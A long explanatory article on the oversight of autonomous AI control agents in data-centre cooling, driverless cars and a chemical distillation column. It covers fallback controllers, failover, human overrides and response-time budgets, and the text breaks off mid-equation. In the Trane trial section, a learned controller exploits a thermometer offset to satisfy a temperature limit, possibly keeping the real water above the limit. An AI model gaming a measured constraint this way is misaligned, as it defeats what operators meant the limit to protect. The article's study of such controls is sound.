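# Safety and oversight of autonomous AI agents in warehouses, delivery fleets, refineries and power systems

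## What autonomous agents do in physical operations and who can stop them

An autonomous agent is software that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. In physical operations, it might raise a cooling temperature, open a valve, send a robot across a warehouse floor or steer a car down a street. Most of the means of stopping such software existed before it did. Refineries had alarms, trip systems and relief valves, and roads had police, decades before any controller learned its behaviour from data. Much of the work of oversight is fitting the new software into these existing safeguards.

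Some agents follow rules that engineers wrote by hand, while others learn by trial and reward (reinforcement learning), usually in a simulator first. In a plant, an agent often changes only a setpoint, the target value, such as a temperature or flow, that a controller is set to hold. An agent that may move a cooling setpoint by two degrees can waste some electricity, while one with unrestricted control of the same chillers can overheat a server hall. It therefore makes sense to define an agent by what it may change without approval, rather than by how sophisticated its software is.

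The industry makes much the same distinction. Russ Ford, an executive at Honeywell, which sells industrial control systems, says in BizTech's *AI Agents on the Factory Floor* (2026) that "an AI copilot advises; an AI agent acts." The article uses the term "agentwashing" for selling a copilot as an agent.

### Three arrangements of authority

Researchers have classified automation by level for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for undersea teleoperation to SAE J3016, the standard whose levels of driving automation California now uses in its rules. A newer scale, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), is based on the user's role, from an operator who directs every action to an observer who has activity logs and an emergency off switch. For physical equipment, three arrangements cover most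 cases.

In the most cautious arrangement, the agent recommends actions and a person decides whether to take them. For example, a program reads the sensors and recommends a lower flow, and an operator approves or rejects the change. The weakness is that a tired or trusting operator may accept every recommendation, a problem that *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists as "meaningless approvals".

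Alternatively, the agent acts while a person watches. It adjusts the cooling every few minutes, and the operator can switch it off at any time if they are still paying attention. In driverless cars, the agent usually acts without a person watching and calls for help when it is unsure. No one watches any one car continuously, so this arrangement depends heavily on the software detecting when it is unsure. One site can mix these arrangements. Ford gives the example of an agent that updates a logbook without being asked but needs explicit authorisation to change a critical production process.

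Most industrial agents today advise or coordinate. James Alan Miller of the trade publisher TechTarget describes them as helping to decide which technician to send, which part the job needs and when a person should review a recommendation. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the American cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies from seven countries, describes similar uses. It lists small predictive models in some local controllers, while at higher levels of a plant's control systems AI mostly raises alerts, predicts maintenance needs and supports operators' decisions. Agents and language models appear mainly in the business networks, away from the machinery.

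Interviews provide less direct evidence for the same conclusion. In *Agentic AI in Industry*, Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies and found production use only at levels 1 to 3 of a six-level scale. They studied software engineering inside industrial firms, so their result is only weak evidence about agents that control physical equipment. But one obstacle they found was the lack of a way to qualify a program whose output varies from run to run, which would presumably be more serious where the output moves equipment.

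### Layers of protection in a plant

A well-designed chemical plant does not rely on any single device or person to stay safe. *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) describes the usual order of protection. The basic control system holds the process near its setpoints. If a reading strays, an alarm sounds and an operator tries to bring it back. If that fails, a safety instrumented system with separate sensors, logic and valves shuts the process down at fixed limits, whatever the basic control system does. The next layer is relief devices, such as a valve that opens under excess pressure, followed by barriers and emergency crews.

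An agent enters this order at the level of the control system and requires a fallback controller, the conventional control system that takes over when someone switches the agent off or it fails. CISA wants every AI-enabled process to be able to return to traditional automation or manual control, with thresholds that trigger the switch. It also advises owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and it considers language models almost certainly unfit to make safety decisions.

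Safety layers add protection only if they fail independently. Bridges (2017) explains in *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations* that a plant may not count on an operator to correct a situation the same operator caused, because whatever led to the error (fatigue, distraction, bad instructions) is probably still present. A plant also generally may not count a control system and an alarm that runs through it as two layers. By the same logic, an agent and an alarm that rely on the same thermometer count as one layer, because a faulty reading can make both fail.

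Regulators also limit how much credit a plant can take for an operator's response to an alarm. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, lets a plant claim that an ordinary safety alarm and the operator's response cut a risk by a factor of at most ten. To claim more, the plant must treat the alarm, the operator and the valve together as a safety instrumented system. Even the factor of ten assumes that the operator can pick out the alarm, which is hard in an alarm flood, when alarms arrive faster than an operator can read and act on them.

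### Layers around a vehicle

A driverless car has no conventional controller to fall back on, since no one is in the driver's seat. Its innermost layer of protection is its own software, which has to detect when a part has failed or when the car is leaving its operational design domain (the roads, weather and other conditions it is meant for). The car should then reach a minimal risk condition, which means it has come to a stable stop because the trip cannot continue.

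The next layer is a remote human. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a draft of rules it adopted that April, distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving, which people often confuse. Remote assistants send advice or answers to a vehicle that keeps driving itself, while remote drivers steer, brake or accelerate it from a distance. Assistance works only if there are enough assistants for all the cars that need help at once. If neither assistance nor remote driving gets a car moving, a field crew has to drive it away or retrieve it.

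California also gives police and firefighters some control over autonomous vehicles. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds, give them access to a manual override, and direct their fleets out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official message.

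Regulators are the last to act and the slowest, so their measures can prevent later crashes but not the one that prompted them. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that the state could previously only suspend or revoke a permit, which it rarely did. It can now also reduce a company's fleet, hours or territory. The main federal tool is the recall, a formal remedy for a safety defect, which for self-driving cars is usually a software update.

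Plants and cars differ most in what happens when they stop. Shutting down a plant costs money and carries some risks, but engineers design a safe state for it to reach. A car that stops in a traffic lane may block a fire engine. California's new reports on immobilised vehicles must state whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle and whether it stopped on railway tracks.

### How a failure comes to light

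Each of these layers depends on a person or a device detecting the fault. The oldest method is a fixed limit, such as an alarm that sounds when a tank is 90 percent full. Fixed limits are easy to test and hard to dispute, but they depend on the sensor working. Akintoye and Harrow recount how a level sensor failed at the Buncefield oil depot in Britain, so the high-level alarm never sounded. The independent switch that should have shut off the flow also failed, and the tank overflowed and exploded.

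Software can catch trouble earlier by using a model to predict what a reading should be and flagging any difference, even when the reading is still within its limits. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why a plant might want this: a good automatic controller can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for its effects until the trend is beyond control. This method typically misses trouble when the plant has changed but the model has not been updated. Models and self-checks also raise false alarms, which can do harm. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a sign within 2.5 seconds of its driving system shutting itself off. According to the California State Assembly, the cause was a diagnostic check that could mistake a trivial rounding difference for an error in the car's position.

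An agent's own uncertainty can also serve as the signal. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the American transport accident investigator, records that the assistant, in Michigan, answered "No". The answer was wrong, and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. More typically, a miss leaves no such record, because the software is confident in its wrong judgment and sends no query.

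That leaves outsiders to report incidents, but their reports arrive late and tend to cover whatever is visible and annoying. The Austin school district reported the run of cars passing its buses. According to the California State Assembly, the state's DMV knew of immobilised cars only through social media and the news. San Francisco's transport authority told another regulator in 2023 that the incidents it had heard of were probably a fraction of the total, since many happened late at night and few witnesses would think to call 911.

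### The time test

Noticing a fault helps only if enough time is left. The condition is simple to write down:

detection + attention + decision + action < time to harm

Process engineers call the right-hand side the process safety time. *Process Safety Time*, from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, defines it as the period between a failure and the hazardous event if the safety function does not act. To estimate it, Akintoye and Harrow divide the gap between the alarm setting and the dangerous value by the rate of change, then check the answer in a simulation. Their estimate starts at the alarm, so it leaves out the time between the fault and the alarm. They tried this method on three faults in a column at a para-xylene plant: gas overheating at a compressor, pressure rising in the column, and liquid draining from its base. All three left far less than the 20 to 30 minutes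 that the industry's alarm guide recommends for an operator's response, so an alarm could not count as a protective layer for any of them.

Bridges accepts much shorter response times, just over 5 minutes from the control room and over 10 minutes out in the plant, if the response takes no more than half the process safety time. Practice may explain the difference, because Bridges counts only responses that operators have drilled or the plant has otherwise validated.

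Two hypothetical cases illustrate the test. In the first, an agent wrongly cuts the cooling in a server hall. The air entering the servers starts at 24 °C and warms by 0.5 °C a minute, setting off an alarm at 27 °C and reaching the 32 °C limit after 16 minutes. In the second, a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 40 km/h. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 9 metres to stop, so the brakes must engage within 1.9 seconds. Every figure here and in the table is an assumption.

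| Step (assumed times) | Server hall, operator | Car, distant person watching | Car, onboard software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 6 min | 0.3 s | 0.2 s |
| Attention | 1 min | 1.5 s | none |
| Decision | 4 min | 1.0 s | 0.1 s |
| Action | 2 min | 0.3 s | 0.2 s |
| Total | 13 min | 3.1 s | 0.5 s |
| Time available | 16 min | 1.9 s | 1.9 s |

The hall passes because the operator finishes three minutes before the limit is reached. It would fail if the air warmed twice as fast. The alarm would come after 3 minutes and the limit after 8, but the operator would still need 7 minutes after the alarm and would finish after 10. If a remote person controlled the car's brakes, the car would travel 34 metres before braking began and would already have passed the pedestrian. The onboard software stops it about 15 metres short of the pedestrian. People outside the car can help only in situations where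 it can safely wait for them.

Half a degree a minute is close to the warming rates measured in a test at Binghamton University. Tradat, Puvvadi and colleagues cut the cooling fans on an aisle of servers drawing 88 kilowatts, supplied with air at 15 °C. The average inlet temperature took about 46 minutes to come close to 32 °C, a rise of roughly 0.4 °C a minute. When they opened the aisle doors five minutes into the failure to relieve the pressure, it took only about 25 minutes, or roughly 0.7 °C a minute. The servers' built-in sensors understated the remaining time by 32 percent, so an operator's estimate of the time left also depends on which sensors they use.

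Denser halls overheat much sooner. *Data Center Temperature Rise During a Cooling System Outage*, a paper by Lin, Zhang and VanGilder from the equipment maker Schneider Electric, puts the worst early rise at 5 °C a minute or more. In its simulations, one small 400-kilowatt hall was too hot everywhere after about five minutes. For liquid-cooled halls of the kind built for AI, *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling* (Wild, 2026) reports a model run in which temperatures passed their limits within seconds when there were no backup-powered pumps and no stored cold water. Both works come from firms that sell related products or services, but the physics is not in dispute. As with the car, an operator cannot be the first protection for a hall like that.

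### People who rarely have to act

Attention and decision are the least reliable entries in the table, because both depend on how often the person has to do the job. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the problem in 1983. Laboratory studies of vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

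Operators also lose skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level in a few smooth steps, while a novice overshoots and corrects, and an expert who has spent years only monitoring may do no better than a novice. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone called to an automated plant by an alarm has no such feel and has to act on very little information while the process is behaving oddly. A remote assistant who receives a question about a street in another state is in much the same position.

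Bainbridge concluded that a failure that develops within seconds needs an automatic response, and that if engineers can't build a reliable one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the process. If operators have a few minutes to react, a heavily practised manual response can give them more time.

Later writers have mostly refined this account. Strauch's review reuses the original title, *Ironies of Automation*, and adds the subtitle "Still Unresolved After All These Years". *The ironies of human factors* (2025) repeats the point that an unskilled monitor would not know what to look for, but it also defends the variability in how people work, arguing that few of the usual remedies would succeed without it. It offers no new measurement of how quickly people take over from current agents. CISA treats the loss of manual skill as a current risk in plants that adopt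 AI.

The remedy is practice, and plants have to provide the most where the automation works best, because operators there get none from the job itself. Bridges suggests that a plant may need to drill each operator on each alarm once a year, and to train operators well enough that they fail to finish in time less than one time in ten.

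## Google's data centres, where software sets the cooling

In 2018 Google announced that software was setting the cooling in several of its data centres without a person approving each change. A data centre suits this kind of experiment because it already has a conventional controller that can take over, and because a poor decision usually wastes electricity well before it endangers the servers.

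Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. Pumped water carries the heat to cooling towers, which release it outdoors by evaporation. When the weather is too warm for the towers alone, chillers (large refrigeration machines) provide the remaining cooling. Operators have to balance these machines because running the towers harder uses more power but reduces the power the chillers need. The best balance shifts with the weather and the load.

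Google's first system only gave advice. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes how DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a group of neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors. The networks predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a building's total energy use to the energy its computers use. Two more groups of networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that the advice would not take the site outside its limits. In a live test, cooling energy use fell by 40 percent. PUE dropped when the team switched the recommendations on and rose again when they switched them off.

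The 40 percent applies to cooling alone. Evans and Gao equate it to a 15 percent cut in overhead, which is the electricity a site uses beyond its computers. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports an industry average PUE of 1.52 in 2026. At an average site, a 15 percent cut in overhead would lower PUE to about 1.44 and total electricity use by about 5 percent. The evidence was also limited. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that Lazic and colleagues criticised the result in 2018 for its lack of peer review and reproducibility.

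*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that Google's operators said they had learned from the AI's recommendations, for example to spread the cooling load over more machines rather than fewer. But they found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. The operators, who held the power of approval, asked for more automation so that they could get the savings without the manual work.

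### One five-minute cycle

Every five minutes, the 2018 system's cloud software takes a snapshot of the sensor readings, and its neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The software discards any combination that would break a safety constraint and sends the data centre the remaining one with the lowest predicted energy use. The local control system checks the instruction against its own constraints before carrying it out.

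Gamble and Gao give no formula, but Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a similar algorithm that DeepMind and Google later tried in commercial buildings. In simplified form, it solves this problem at each step:

choose *a* to minimise E(*a*) + k·σ_E(*a*)

subject to *a*_min ≤ *a* ≤ *a*_max and T(*a*) + k·σ_T(*a*) ≤ T_max

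Here *a* is a combination of settings, E(*a*) is the energy use the networks predict for it, and T(*a*) is the highest temperature they predict. The σ terms measure uncertainty. The team trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data, and σ is the standard deviation of the ten predictions. The constant k, which the team set to 1, determines how heavily σ counts.

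The software can always keep its settings between *a*_min and *a*_max, because it never proposes values outside that range. The temperature limit is less certain, because it applies to future temperatures and holds only if the predictions are good.

Suppose the air entering the servers must stay at or below 27 °C, and the software is comparing three setpoints for the chilled water. All the figures are invented.

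| Water setpoint | Predicted power | Predicted peak air temperature | Peak plus uncertainty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 °C | 520 ± 5 kW | 24.0 ± 0.3 °C | 24.3 °C | Allowed, scores 525 |
| 9 °C | 480 ± 10 kW | 25.4 ± 0.5 °C | 25.9 °C | Allowed, scores 490 |
| 11 °C | 440 ± 15 kW | 26.6 ± 0.9 °C | 27.5 °C | Removed |

The software sends 9 °C, which has the lower score of the two remaining settings. The 11 °C setting would use 40 kW less, and its predicted peak is within the limit, but the networks' predictions of that peak vary too much. If more data reduced the uncertainty from 0.9 to 0.3 °C, the cautious estimate would be 26.9 °C and the software would choose 11 °C. To collect such data, the version for commercial buildings uses 5 percent of its decisions to try allowed settings that look promising but uncertain.

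A bad setting can stay in place for five minutes before the next cycle replaces it. If that setting effectively cut off the cooling, a hall that warms by 0.5 °C a minute would gain 2.5 °C in that time. At 5 °C a minute, the fastest early rate that Lin, Zhang and VanGilder give for a dense hall, it would gain 25 °C. The next cycle would come too late to protect such a hall, so it needs faster equipment on site.

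### Eight safety mechanisms

Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms and describe most of them in a single line each, so some of the failures named here are inferences from how the mechanisms work.

Some of the mechanisms act before an instruction reaches any machinery. Uncertainty estimation removes actions in which the software has low confidence, which guards against guesswork in conditions that the training data barely covered. In two-layer verification, the software checks each action against constraints that the operators have defined, and the local control system then checks it against its own constraints. The second check can catch a bug in the cloud software or a corrupted instruction. Constant communication between the cloud and the site addresses the risk of a broken link, which could otherwise leave the plant running on an old instruction while the weather changed.

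An action that passes every check can still turn out badly if the prediction behind it was wrong. Continuous monitoring is meant to detect when the software has violated a constraint. Automatic failover then puts the plant into a neutral state, even if no operator notices in time. The transfer is gradual because a sudden jump in settings could disrupt the plant. Chillers, for example, should not start and stop too often, and Luo and colleagues had to limit theirs to one change every two hours.

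The last two mechanisms are the fallback controller, which runs on the site's existing rules, and the human override. Operators can leave AI control at any time, including for a fault that no constraint covers. The fallback controller then takes over, so they don't have to run the plant by hand. This makes the loss of manual skill that Bainbridge worried about less urgent, although an operator still has to judge whether the rules are working well enough. The site loses only the energy savings while the AI is off.

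Several of these mechanisms could fail together because the predictions, the constraint checks and the monitoring all need sensor readings. Gamble and Gao do not say whether the local checks use separate sensors. They also do not report how many failovers occurred or how often operators switched the software off. Those counts would be the best evidence of how well the design works in practice.

### What Google saved and what it gave up

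The system improved cooling efficiency by about 12 percent when it launched and by about 30 percent nine months later. Over the same period, its training data grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. Some of the improvement came from methods the operators had not expected. Dan Fuenffinger, one of the operators, said the software learned to use winter conditions to make colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling.

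The 30 percent figure measures the change in power used per unit of cooling since before AI control, so it is not directly comparable with the 40 percent of 2016. Comparisons with the past can also reflect other changes, such as new equipment or different weather, although Google's twelve-month average should even out the seasons.

For safety, Google confined the software to a narrower operating range than it could have used, and Gamble and Gao acknowledge that this reduced the energy savings. In the example above, a similar limit would ban any setpoint over 8 °C, whatever the networks predicted. The software would then have to send 7 °C, and the plant would use 40 kW more. Google planned to widen the range as the technology matured. A wider range makes the plant depend more on the predictions and takes the software into conditions where it has less data.

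### The trial in two commercial buildings

Luo and colleagues tested the approach outside Google with Trane, a supplier of building management systems. The sites were a chiller plant serving several buildings on a university campus and a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Both were in some ways harder to control than a Google data centre, because demand changed with the number of people in the buildings and the software had to coordinate several chillers. Every five minutes, the software considered up to 100,000 candidate actions and had to choose one within a minute.

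The trial provided a much better comparison than Google's own figures. For three months at each site, the software and Trane's rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days. The team excluded the first two hours after each handover, so that one controller's effects wouldn't count in the other's results, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. Under the software, the plant used 9 percent less energy at the university and 13 percent less at the complex, even though engineers had tuned the rule-based controller beforehand.

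The savings were smallest when the weather was hot and the load was high, because the equipment was running close to its maximum and there was little left to optimise. A plant in that state also has the least spare capacity to absorb a mistake, so those hours are an obvious time to leave the conventional controller in charge.

Other plants can probably learn more from the obstacles than from the savings. The first obstacle was that the rule-based controller had made nearly the same choices throughout the historical data, so the networks learned to predict energy use from the conditions and ignore the settings. Their predictions looked accurate but were useless for choosing between actions.

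The team found the problem by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the prediction moved as an engineer would expect. At a low load, for instance, two chillers should use more energy than one. The team combined dozens of these checks into a score, which became the main test for deploying a new model. It also trained only on data from days when the software was in control, discarding about ten times as much data from the rule-based controller.

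Writing down the safety constraints was also difficult. The software had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on the resulting conditions. Facility managers could easily say whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never needed to list every rule in advance. Some of the rules conflicted and left the software with no permitted action. Others forbade things that the rule-based controller was already doing. The team noticed these problems because an overly strict constraint interferes with operation, but a missing constraint stays hidden until something goes wrong.

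Faulty sensors also caused problems. Some were stuck on one value, some drifted, and some used different units from the constraints. In one case, a chiller's thermometer read 2 °F higher than the one on the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. The software learned to set the chiller to 47 °F so that the main thermometer would read 45 °F. Luo and colleagues count this among the software's improvements, which is correct if the main thermometer was accurate. If it was reading low, the software had learned to keep the water above the limit while the thermometer showed 45 °F.

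The learned model predicted only 15 minutes ahead, which is too short for deciding whether to switch off a chiller that may be needed within two hours. The engineers therefore wrote rules for how many chillers to run and used the model to choose the other settings.

The rule-based controller stayed in charge by default, and the software could take over only after an operator flipped a switch. Control returned automatically to the rule-based controller if the software broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance or produced no action. Trane and the researchers could each switch the software off if they were uncomfortable with its recommendations, and only Trane could then turn it back on.

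### Who uses such control now

Some of the largest data centre operators let software adjust their cooling. Uptime Institute (2025), an industry research and certification body, reports that Google's system still sets chillers, pumps and airflow every five minutes. Meta uses AI to fine-tune its supply water temperature and to coordinate chillers and pumps.

Most other operators are wary. In the survey by Donnellan and colleagues, 31 percent said they would let a properly trained AI system control settings such as cooling setpoints within fixed ranges, down from 35 percent in 2025. Only 16 percent would let it change the configuration of mechanical and electrical equipment, while 71 percent would let it analyse sensor data or prioritise alarms. The survey asked what operators would allow, so the share that uses such control may be lower. Donnellan and colleagues think reports of AI errors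 in other businesses explain some of the caution. Companies with experience of such systems also rarely publish their results, for fear of helping competitors.

Suppliers are keener on AI. In Uptime Institute's *The Vendor Perspective* (2026), 37 percent of vendors said they already offered AI features, and cooling optimisation was one of the most common uses. Jim Gao, who co-wrote both of Google's accounts, now runs Phaidra, a company that sells AI control for data centres. *Semantic Blindness* (Singh and Levstik, 2026) describes Phaidra's products as a language-model assistant that helps operators troubleshoot and specialised agents that optimise the equipment. In March 2026, Phaidra announced a method for managing liquid cooling in AI data centres, developed with NVIDIA and CoreWeave. These data centres can overheat within seconds if the pumps stop, so an agent can make the cooling more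 efficient but cannot replace automatic backup.

The best recent evidence from a working data centre comes from China. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a controller on existing records, so it did not have to learn by trial and error on live equipment. They then used it to control air-cooling units in a large commercial facility, and they report energy savings of 14 to 21 percent over 2,000 hours of experiments, with no violations of safety or operating constraints. These results are encouraging, but 2,000 hours is less than three months, and rare faults could easily take longer to appear.

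Much of the other work has been tested only in simulation. For example, *New software could cut cooling energy use by 25% in data centers* (Tkacik, 2026) describes an agent that Penn State researchers trained in a virtual data centre. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that researchers who predict data-centre behaviour rarely measure how much energy their predictions save. Some operators report double-digit savings, but Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that these figures are often not comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site can achieve.

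Researchers disagree about what to call Google's system. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it may be a form of predictive control. Luo and colleagues, many of whom work at DeepMind or Google, call their own method reinforcement learning and say its core is similar to that of Google's system. The label matters little for oversight, because in either case the software acts on predictions that may be wrong, and an operator needs to be able to take control away from it.

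### What lost cooling costs

A cooling failure at a data centre in Aurora, Illinois, in November 2025 shows how much can depend on a cooling plant. CyrusOne runs the site, which houses the trading systems of CME Group, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges. On the day before Thanksgiving, staff and contractors switched the cooling towers to a cold-weather mode. According to Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025), they did not follow the standard procedure for draining the towers before freezing weather, and the cooling system became overloaded. CME said the first attempts to fix the problem made it worse and eventually caused several chillers to fail.

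CyrusOne first told its clients of a problem at 4:19 a.m. Central time on Thanksgiving, according to Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025). CME did not announce by email that its markets had halted until 8:41 p.m., more than 16 hours later. The operators had detected the fault long before then and had time to act, but their actions made the problem worse.

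The temperature inside the data centre passed 38 °C despite the cold weather, as Doherty, Almeida and colleagues (2025) report in *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb*. The outage lasted more than 10 hours and stopped trading in contracts on oil, gold, interest rates and much else. CME handled an average of more than 26 million contracts a day in October. *Chicago data centre outage forced clearers to turn away clients* reports that banks had to refuse trading and clearing business. Goldman Sachs also paused a planned $1.3 billion bond sale for CyrusOne. The holiday probably limited the damage, since trading was lighter than usual.

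The reported cause of the cooling failure was human error, and nothing in the reporting suggests that AI played a part. Bloomberg's reporting, carried by Carrier Management (2025), describes a site about two decades old that did not automate critical functions. Industry executives said the incident showed the danger of lacking basic automatic temperature controls and systems that can override human mistakes. The failure is therefore not evidence against autonomous cooling. If anything, it shows that the human operators such software would replace also make serious errors. CyrusOne has since revised its cold-weather procedures, increased staff training and put more engineers on site.

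Failure to follow procedures is the leading cause of outages that involve human error, but more automation can bring different kinds of problems, according to Uptime Institute's *Uptime Announces Annual Outage Analysis Report 2026* (2026). Switching between cooling modes, the step that went wrong in Aurora, was also a decision the software could make in the Trane trial. Luo and colleagues found it difficult to handle because each mode has its own actions and constraints.

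A fallback controller can undo a bad decision, but if the chillers fail, the remaining option is to move the computing elsewhere. Futurism's *In Irony-Soaked Incident, Amazon Data Center Shuts Down Due to High Temperatures* describes a later case in which an Amazon data centre in northern Virginia overheated. Engineers rerouted customer traffic to other facilities, but some customers still had long outages. CME had a backup site near New York but decided against using it because it expected a short outage, based on the information it had at the time.

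## A chemical distillation column run by reinforcement learning

ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, uses software to set two valves on a distillation column in Yokkaichi. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for tyres, seals and hoses. Conventional controllers had failed at setting these valves, whereas they could already do the job that Google's cooling software took over. ENEOS's software comes from Yokogawa, a Japanese supplier of industrial control systems, and has been in use for more than four years.

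### Why operators set the valves by hand

A distillation column separates liquids by boiling point. When the mixture is heated, the substance with the lower boiling point evaporates more readily, rises and condenses higher up. The butadiene at Yokkaichi comes mixed with hydrocarbons that boil at nearly the same temperature, so small disturbances can spoil the separation.

Operators had to keep the column's liquid level steady to protect product quality. They also wanted to use as much waste heat as possible, because the rest came from steam, which costs money. Rain or snow could upset the balance by suddenly changing the outdoor temperature, and the feed's composition varied daily. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an account of a 2026 talk by ENEOS Materials manager Yoshiro Sakura, operators adjusted the two valves about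 every 15 minutes.

The plant already had two kinds of automatic control. Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control corrects a reading according to how far it is from the setpoint, how long it has been off and how fast it is changing. Yokogawa (2022) explains that PID works poorly when several disturbances occur at once or targets change often. Advanced process control (APC) uses a mathematical model of the plant to choose setpoints for the PID controllers, but it works poorly with rapid vaporisation and with major changes in raw materials or machinery. Yokogawa has an interest in pointing out these weaknesses, but the plant's staff also say, in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, that they had tried and failed to automate the valves with APC and with the distributed control system (DCS), the computers that run the plant's ordinary controls.

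Manual control of this kind is fairly common. *AI Enables Industrial Autonomous Operations* (van der Bijl, 2023) cites expert estimates that up to 30 percent of industrial control loops run in manual mode, although van der Bijl also works for Yokogawa.

The new software sets the valve openings directly instead of giving a setpoint to a PID controller. The limits on the software's output therefore matter more, because a bad decision reaches the valve without passing through a PID controller.

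### How the algorithm learns

Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), in 2018. Zhu, Cui and colleagues introduced it that year in *Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming for Vinyl Acetate Monomer Plant Model Control*. The companies have not published the exact version that runs the column, but *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control* (Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara, 2020) describes KDPP, the simpler algorithm FKDPP is based on, in enough detail to follow.

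KDPP was tested on a training rig with three water tanks, one above another. A valve controls the flow into the top tank, and the aim is to hold the bottom tank at 30 percent full. This is hard to do by hand because the water takes time to run through the upper tanks.

The program's *state*, meaning what it knows at each step, consisted of six readings: three water levels, two flows and the valve's position. Its *action*, every two seconds, was to change the valve opening by −3, −1, 0, +1 or +3 percentage points. Its *reward* was

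R = 0.1 × (30 − |L − 30|)

where L is the level of the bottom tank in percent. The program earned 3 points per step at the target, 2 points at a level of 20 or 40 percent, and nothing when the tank was empty. After 200 steps the program updated its policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The tank was then empty again for the next trial. Thirty trials took about four hours.

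The policy update is what lets the method learn from so few trials. Many algorithms jump to whichever action looks best so far, which is risky when a lucky trial can make a poor action look good. *Dynamic Policy Programming* (2010) moves the policy gradually instead. *Goal-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration for Robotic Cloth Manipulation* (2022), which uses the same method to train robots, gives the rule as a penalty on change. The program maximises

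expected reward − (1/η) × D_KL(new policy, old policy)

Here D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they move apart. The solution is

π_new(a|s) ∝ π_old(a|s) × exp(η × Q(s,a))

where π(a|s) is the probability of action *a* in state *s*, and Q(s,a) is the estimated long-run reward of that action. The constant η sets how far a single update can go.

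Suppose a program has a 20 percent chance of closing a valve slightly, a 60 percent chance of leaving it alone and a 20 percent chance of opening it slightly. It estimates the three actions' long-run rewards at 10, 11 and 12. With η = 0.5, the new probabilities are 12, 57 and 31 percent, so opening becomes more likely, but leaving the valve alone is still the most likely action. With η = 5, the probability of opening rises to 98 percent.

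The "kernel" in the name refers to how the program estimates Q. The program cannot visit every possible combination of readings, so it estimates the value of a new state from similar states it has visited. This reduces the number of trials needed, but the estimates are least reliable in conditions unlike any seen in training.

On the rig, the learned controller brought the level to within 5 percent of the target in 82 seconds, while a PID controller overshot and took 208 seconds. But PID was more accurate once the level had settled, with an average of 29.96 percent, compared with 31.36 percent for the learned controller. The learned controller also needed four sets of readings per step. When Takami and colleagues gave it only one, it never settled reliably.

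Yokogawa's often-repeated figure of 30 trials excludes the work of getting the algorithm to learn at all. *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control*, which tests a related method on a simulated chemical plant, acknowledges that much of the set-up time in practice goes into trial and error, such as tuning the algorithm's parameters.

### Why more valves make learning harder

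The number of possible combinations of valve settings grows very quickly with the number of valves a program controls. Kanokogi's *Case Study AI Based Autonomous Control* describes an early test of FKDPP on a simulated vinyl acetate plant with four valves and nine sensors. If each valve has five possible settings, there are 625 combinations, and a fifth valve would raise the number to 3,125. In thirty trials of 200 steps, as on the water rig, the program could try each of the 625 combinations fewer than ten times on average, spread over many different states.

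FKDPP copes by splitting the policy into factors, one for each valve:

π(a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄|s) = π₁(a₁|s) × π₂(a₂|s) × π₃(a₃|s) × π₄(a₄|s)

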